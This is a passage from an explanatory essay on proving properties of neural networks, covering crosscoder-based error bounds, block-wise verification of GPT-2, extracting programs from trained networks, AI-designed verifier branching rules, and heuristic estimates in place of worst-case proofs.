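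The 2026 paper also shows what happens when someone removes that bottleneck. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one list of features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about its model, so nobody has to write a new proof each time. The recipe bounds the error layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the error bound after one layer, the next is

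$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference and $e_l$ is the new error that the description adds there. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01. If no layer stretches differences, the bound after ten layers is 0.1. If each can double them, it is

$$0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10.23$$

The researchers tried crosscoders on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They got a meaningful bound for a single layer of ordinary neurons, but the bound for the whole model guaranteed nothing. They had expected this, since a crosscoder leaves much of the model unexplained. In one test, they replaced the real activity in a layer with the crosscoder's description of it. The first layer kept more than 90% of the performance it contributes, but the last layer kept only 13%.

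Training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates at each neuron could help, because a proof can then follow that feature and treat the others as a small error. This training raised the share of a layer's contribution kept by the dominant features alone from 10% to about 60%, and future versions may well yield a useful bound for a small model. But the improvement came from changing what the crosscoder learned, whereas automating the proof had removed the work of writing it and left the error terms in place.

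### Checking the explanation, one block at a time

A proof based on an explanation of a model is only as good as the match between the two. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used neural network verification to measure that match in real language models. The explanations came from simpler networks that, like crosscoders, stand in for part of a model and produce features people can label. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen indicated a dangerous request. After a small change of wording, the features were about workplace culture.

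Ladner and Althoff built a network that computes the difference between a part of the model and its stand-in. They then used a verifier to bound the largest difference over a region around a sentence and its rewordings. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, this gave proved bounds in every layer, but they were large and grew in later layers. Attacks showed that the real mismatch grew too, so the increase was not only due to loose bounds.

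Training the stand-in to be easy to verify cut the bound by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the twenty strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer followed by a layer of ordinary neurons. For each block, the verifier would prove that inputs from one box always produce outputs in another. If each block's output box fits inside the next block's input box, the results combine into a proof about the whole model. As in the lemma for the forty copies, the work for each part adds up instead of multiplying. If each of twelve blocks needed 1,000 cases, the proof would take 12,000 cases, compared with $10^{36}$ if the cases multiplied.

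Choosing the boxes resembles choosing invariants for a program, which AI provers already do well. This is probably the objection's best chance of succeeding. But so far the boxes do not fit. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the input region the verifier could handle was about five times too small, and Ladner and Althoff say verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They had AI formalise their proofs in Lean, which made the theory more trustworthy but did not make the boxes fit. They expect the developer may have to retrain some blocks.

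*BlockCert* (2025) extracts simplified mechanisms from individual transformer blocks and attaches certificates that a small checker can confirm. Researchers have also used verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a network that provably behave like the whole network over a region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this work and compact proofs are still limited to small models because the proof techniques are hard to scale.

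### Turning a network back into a program

If someone could extract an ordinary program from a trained network, AI provers could work on the program instead. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

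1. Train the smallest network that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and treat each cluster as one exact state.
4. Search for short formulas that describe how the states change, and write them out in Python.

For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters representing two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry, which is how children learn to add on paper. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, the language model used for comparison, did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks from examples.

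"Correct" here meant 100% accuracy in tests. That is enough if a developer then deploys the program and discards the network, because an AI prover can verify the program itself, and all the savings from software verification apply. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend replacing networks with verified programs in powerful systems, and Tegmark was also one of Michaud's coauthors.

If the developer keeps the network, somebody also has to prove that it agrees with the program on every input:

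$$\forall x:\; f(x) = p(x)$$

Proving that the network matches the program p is another neural network verification problem, with p as the specification. Rounding the hidden states to clusters simplifies the program but discards the small deviations that the proof would have to bound.

By November 2026, language models could read some networks without any special system. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that OpenAI's model Astra wrote, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. The researchers gave other AI agents the weights and the game's rules but did not let them run the network or simulate the game. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated the network into Python code that matched it in every game state, although it could not write a strong Breakout network itself.

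This looks like the ability that the objection needs, but the network was unusually readable. The paper compares it with a network trained on the game in the normal way:

| | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

Astra planned a strategy and then encoded it, so there was a program to recover, whereas the trained network has many small weights that nobody chose deliberately.

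Developers can also restrict training so that the result is always readable. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers designed so that their learned computation converts directly into Python. The extracted code reveals errors that cannot be seen from an accuracy score. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of an item but could not give the right answer because seven was not among its possible outputs. A prover could use such code much as it uses code written by a person. However, this approach limits how the model can be designed, and a model that can represent a correct program may still fail to learn it.

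With program extraction, easier proof writing therefore helps in two situations, when a program can replace the network and when the developer builds the network to be readable. Researchers have done this only for small networks and well-defined tasks. A program extracted from a large language model might itself contain billions of numbers, in which case extracting it would help little.

### Letting AI design the verifier

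An AI could improve the verifier without changing the network. A natural target is the rule for choosing which neuron to split next. A bad choice can slow the verifier but cannot make it unsound, so an AI can try thousands of rules and keep the fastest without proving anything.

*Evo-B&B* (2026) does this for general integer programming, whose solvers also use branch and bound. A language model writes rules for choosing splits and the next case to examine, then improves them over many rounds. The paper's comparison includes LLM4Branch, an earlier method of this kind. On three sets of problems, LLM4Branch took 20, 126 and 486 seconds, while the solver's default rule took 37, 305 and 1,188. LLM4Branch examined more cases than the default on all three sets, so it must have saved time by taking less time on each case.

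People have already improved neural network verifiers by designing a better way to choose splits. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier tries possible splits and looks at the resulting bounds before committing to one. What it learns from the discarded attempts can also help later in the search. Adding this method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN let them solve up to 57% more questions. AI-designed splitting rules might do as well or better, with less research effort.

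But verifying the forty copies requires at least 3.5 billion cases, whatever the order of the splits. A rule that made the search 2.4 times as fast, like the largest gain for LLM4Branch above, would let the verifier handle fewer than two more copies in the same time. Avoiding the exponential growth requires tighter bounds or a way to use the network's structure.

AI could also help to invent better bounds, and easier proof writing would be directly useful here. A wrong bound makes a verifier unsound, so people are rightly careful about new ones. An AI could propose a bound, test it on benchmarks and prove in Lean that it is always valid. Researchers could then explore thousands of candidates without checking each proof by hand. This is an exception to the claim that easier proof writing does not change the solver's limits. How large an exception it is depends on whether much better bounds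 exist, and nobody knows whether they do for networks with attention, where the current bounds are loosest.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that another way to deal with errors that have no structure is to stop assuming the worst. They point to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs. The idea is to estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone finds a reason they are not. If two events each have a probability of one half, the first estimate of the probability that both happen is one quarter. If someone then shows that the second always follows the first, the estimate rises to one half.

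The stray weights between the forty copies show how much this can gain. Each ReLU receives 78 stray inputs, each between −1 and 1 and multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. A proof that bounds one ReLU has to allow for a shift of 0.78. If the inputs are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{\frac{78}{3}} \approx 0.051$$

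which is about fifteen times smaller. In a deep network, where worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer, the difference could be far greater. An estimate of this kind might therefore say something informative about a large model for which every known proof technique gives an empty bound. AI could also do much of the work, since finding the reasons why parts are not independent is a matter of understanding the network.

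The method avoids loose bounds by giving up the guarantee for every input. A kernel could certify only that the estimate was calculated correctly, and the estimate can still be wrong if the network contains a connection that nobody noticed. The estimate is also least reliable against an attacker. Someone who knows the weights can set each of the 78 inputs to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight, which produces the full shift of 0.78.
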